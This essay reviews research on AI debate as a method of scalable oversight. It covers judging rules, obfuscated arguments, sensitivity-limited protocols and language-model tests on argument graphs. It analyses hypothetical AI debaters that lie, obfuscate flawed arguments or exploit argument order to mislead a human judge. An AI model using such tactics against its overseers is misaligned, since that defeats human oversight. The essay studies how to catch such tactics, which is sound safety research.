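Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge, and training rewards the one that wins. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it to a single disputed point that she can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's computer program. One system writes the code, and the other says a certain function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the company runs, and a person can look that up.

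*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for an AI research agent inside an AI company. The developer would have to show that training has made the system good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate its remaining errors. Incentives matter most for the second condition, because if a false answer could earn more than a true one, a system that got better at the game would become less honest.

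Buhl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is correct, whereas a truthful agent in ArgMD discloses all its arguments, sound or not. The two approaches have more similar targets for the outcome. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate with a hypothetical, infeasible one that includes every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. ArgMD's target is what the judge would accept if she knew every agent's arguments. Neither target is the truth itself, and Buhl and colleagues separately claim that the exhaustive debate would mostly reach true answers.

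They do not make that comparison themselves. Alexander Heckett and Vincent Conitzer do link the two fields in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, which they present as a contribution to AI debate and which cites ArgMD as related research.

### Judging by four examples a side

In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. She has no time to study the record, so she asks two economists who know it well and argue for opposite sides. There have been 40 increases in 200 periods. Of the 40 increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but she does not know which economist has the larger number. Each economist shows her four cases, which she checks. An economist who shows a case that does not support his side loses at once.

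Both economists can easily find four cases, so she learns nothing from the cases alone. But there are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, and only 70 ways to choose four from 8. She can use this difference by announcing an arbitrary preference that has nothing to do with wages, for instance for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it.

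Heckett and Conitzer's rule applies the same idea on a larger scale. For each economist separately, the politician gives each of the roughly 65 million possible sets of four cases a probability of about 0.0045 of being marked. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for every pair of marked sets she tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win. If neither economist shows a marked set, the winner is random. She publishes the whole rule before the debate. On average, the economist with 32 cases can choose from about 162 marked sets, while the weaker economist has 0.3. The weaker economist usually has none and loses. If he has one, the stronger economist needs just one marked set that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer prove that rules drawn this way pick the wrong economist with an average probability of at most 0.000035, so at least one rule has an error probability that low.

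This works only if the economists know each other's cases, since the stronger one has to choose a set that beats whatever his opponent might show. If they don't, the politician can rank all the sets at random and pick the economist who shows the higher-ranked one. Each economist then has a dominant strategy of showing his highest-ranked set, although this discloses only four cases. The weaker economist wins if the highest-ranked of the 36,030 available sets is one of his 70. The probability of this is about 0.0019, some 55 times the other bound. No method can eliminate this difference in general. Heckett and Conitzer construct debates with private information in which the error falls only in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options. When the debaters know each other's options, the error can fall faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in that ratio.

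When debaters have private information, the judge's task can become harder if the debater who should win is given more options. Suppose the debater in the wrong holds one sign, either rock, paper or scissors, and the debater in the right holds only the sign that beats it. The ordinary rules of the game then always pick the right winner. But if the debater in the right holds all three signs and cannot see which one his opponent has, every rule has an error of at least 1/6.

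A good rule is much easier to find by chance than a perfect one. Heckett and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a debate has any rule that never picks the wrong winner, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Calculating how often a given rule errs takes polynomial time in the size of the debate's full description, but that description can be enormous. In the minimum-wage example, the rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

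### Why the economists do not simply hand over their lists

The revelation principle would normally allow the politician to consider only rules under which both economists report everything they know. But Heckett and Conitzer point out that the principle can fail when the facts limit what an agent can report.

For example, suppose an employer wants interpreters with a language level of 2 or 3, and she can detect applicants who overstate their level by two but not by one. She can hire everyone who claims level 3 undetected. Applicants at level 2 will exaggerate and get the job, while those at level 1 would be detected if they claimed level 3. A rule under which everyone reports honestly cannot achieve this, because it would have to accept people who claim level 2, and then applicants at level 1 would claim level 2 too.

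In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont formulated the *nested range condition*, which excludes such cases. It requires that if type A can pass as type B, and type B as type C, then type A can also pass as type C. The employer's applicants violate it, because a level 1 applicant can pass as level 2 and a level 2 applicant can pass as level 3, but a level 1 applicant cannot pass as level 3.

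Heckett and Conitzer do not apply the condition to ArgMD, but it is easy to check. An agent that can hide arguments but not invent them can pass as any type whose arguments are a subset of its own. A subset of a subset is a subset, so the condition holds, and so does the revelation principle. The condition also holds without a verifier, since every agent can then report anything.

The condition would fail for the economists, however, if the politician asked for complete lists and let each economist choose four entries for her to check. An economist with cases 1 to 8 could claim to have cases 5 to 12, and one with cases 5 to 12 could claim 9 to 16. But the economist with cases 1 to 8 could not claim 9 to 16, because he would have none of those cases to show. The obvious honest rule of favouring the longer list would also fail, since the weaker economist would pad his.

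### Arguments too long to check

The politician can check each case herself, but AI debate is also meant for arguments with so many steps that nobody can check them all, and a debater can exploit their length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debater, Alice, who claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which would take far too long. In an *obfuscated argument* like this one, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

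*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) responds by limiting how much may depend on a single sub-claim. Alice answers the question, splits her answer into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answer must follow from these judgements by an agreed formula, such as a majority vote. Bob then either shows that the split is too sensitive to error, in which case Alice loses, or picks one sub-claim at random for her to split in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

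In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a chance of at least 17/66, just over 1/4, of catching a lie. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her claim, a single false entry can reverse the result, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. Bob can then object that the split is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 entries are correct.

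Li and colleagues use a general measure of this sensitivity, *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. In the example with 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each gives a total of about 3.9. With 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Bob picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If the protocol limits the sensitivity to at most ρ and Alice has answered falsely, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

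Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed to make detection likely is proportional to ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims at each split, a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three rounds, one debate catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/64. About 300 debates raise this to 99%, and each needs one human judgement. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. The protocol saves no work for the argument about the prime number, because one false interval is enough to refute Alice and the sensitivity therefore equals the number of intervals. Either she exceeds the limit and loses, or Bob needs about as many debates as there are intervals at the bottom.

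A matching lower bound shows that no other protocol can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε, even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument. A checker who asks for fewer will too often miss some set of judgements that would reverse the answer. The proof assumes that the checker can question human judges but knows nothing about how they decide. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols would have to relax this assumption.

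### What honesty asks of the loser

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had earlier addressed obfuscated arguments with *prover-estimator debate*. In each round, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward grows with his error. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, so he is probably off by only 10 percentage points on whichever one Alice picks. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, and her reward is very small.

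Their theorem also requires arguments that are not too sensitive to error. A July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint's definition of this sensitivity. An honest Alice with a suitable argument gains on average against any Bob. For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who limits her gains, but his strategy depends on hers, and the limit holds only on average over many questions. Correct answers therefore follow only in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds.

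Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob does not need to know Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues say that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and they expect this to make training more stable. Their theorems prove that honesty is dominant for Alice, provided that she can answer the sub-claims and find a split within the limit. If she answers correctly and splits honestly, she wins whatever Bob does. The theorems prove slightly less for Bob. Suppose Alice's claim is true and 60 of the 99 papers support it, but she says 66. If Bob knew which six entries were false, he could pick one and win, while picking at random finds one only 1 time in 11. Random picking is therefore not dominant for Bob under ArgMD's definition. This does not harm the judge, because Alice's answer was right.

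Under ArgMD's guarantee, which Li and colleagues do not discuss, the requirement on a party who is in the wrong is different. An agent whose focal argument is going to fail must still disclose everything it has, but it does not have to give up its position. Disclosing everything leaves the agent no worse off when the theorems' conditions hold.

In both AI protocols, Alice chooses which answer to defend, and honesty means not defending a false one. If her trainers assigned her a false claim, honesty would not help her. In Li and colleagues' protocol, truthful answers about the sub-claims would contradict the claim and she would lose at once, whereas a lie might survive the random check. The guarantee therefore depends on letting her choose her side. When Alice is right, Bob's position is closer to that of ArgMD's losing agent. He picks sub-claims as prescribed and loses, without having to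 admit that she is right. No other strategy would have done better against an honest Alice.

### Language models and the record of defeats

The judge in ArgMD starts with a correct record of which argument defeats which. When people or AI systems argue in ordinary language, someone has to work out which arguments defeat which, and researchers have tested whether language models can do this.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 19 online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*. The models were given the arguments and had to say which ones support or defeat which others. On a scale where 1 means that a model found every link and added none, the best average scores were 0.71 for the online debates and 0.59 for the play. The models also ranked the arguments by strength, and their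 rankings correlated only moderately with those a formula computed from the links. The best correlations were 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. When the researchers changed the order of the arguments but not the links, the correlation for one model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. A debater might therefore gain by moving an argument rather than hiding it, which ArgMD's theorems do not cover. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date.

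In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) used a more recent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to review finished argument graphs, and it still made mistakes. They planted defects such as missing fields and circular support in graphs of 112 short texts. The model caught at least 93% of each kind in all three attempts. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as defective, and for 6.2% of the correct graphs its verdict changed between identical requests. One type of false alarm arose because the model misread an exception that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program checks for the same defects without such errors, although it cannot determine whether one argument really answers another. The changing verdicts are a separate problem for ArgMD, which assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule.

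In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) removed the difficulty of ordinary language by writing 1,440 problems in formal notation, most of them based on the grounded extension. They tested 18 models, but not Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. When it had to explain why a claim fails, by finding where the claim's support breaks down and which defeaters are responsible, it solved only 57.5% completely, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100.

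Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems of this kind. Its success on constructive tasks, such as changing a set of arguments to get a claim accepted or rejected, rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On tasks that mostly require analysing existing arguments, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. If debate training had the same effect, models would improve much faster at debating than at judging.

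Having a model produce only the argument graph and a program compute the verdict does not always help, even though a program can compute the grounded extension exactly. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. It was right 74.38% of the time when asked directly. Accuracy fell to about 65% with ArgLLM, an existing method in which the model writes supporting and opposing arguments and a formula weighs them. Han and colleagues' method, which builds arguments from each speaker's point of view, reached 78.41%. However, it starts from the estimate of a second model that scored 76.99% alone, and it reached only 74.75% with a neutral starting point. The test also measures how well a method predicts which side won, and that side may not have been right.

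In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues used the grounded extension itself to sort conflicting evidence from the web. When two items contradicted each other, the more credible one defeated the other. On one set of questions, telling the model which items the grounded extension contained lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. Adding the credibility scores raised accuracy to 80.33%. In 73% of these cases the grounded extension contained every item, so it gave the model no reason to prefer one over another.
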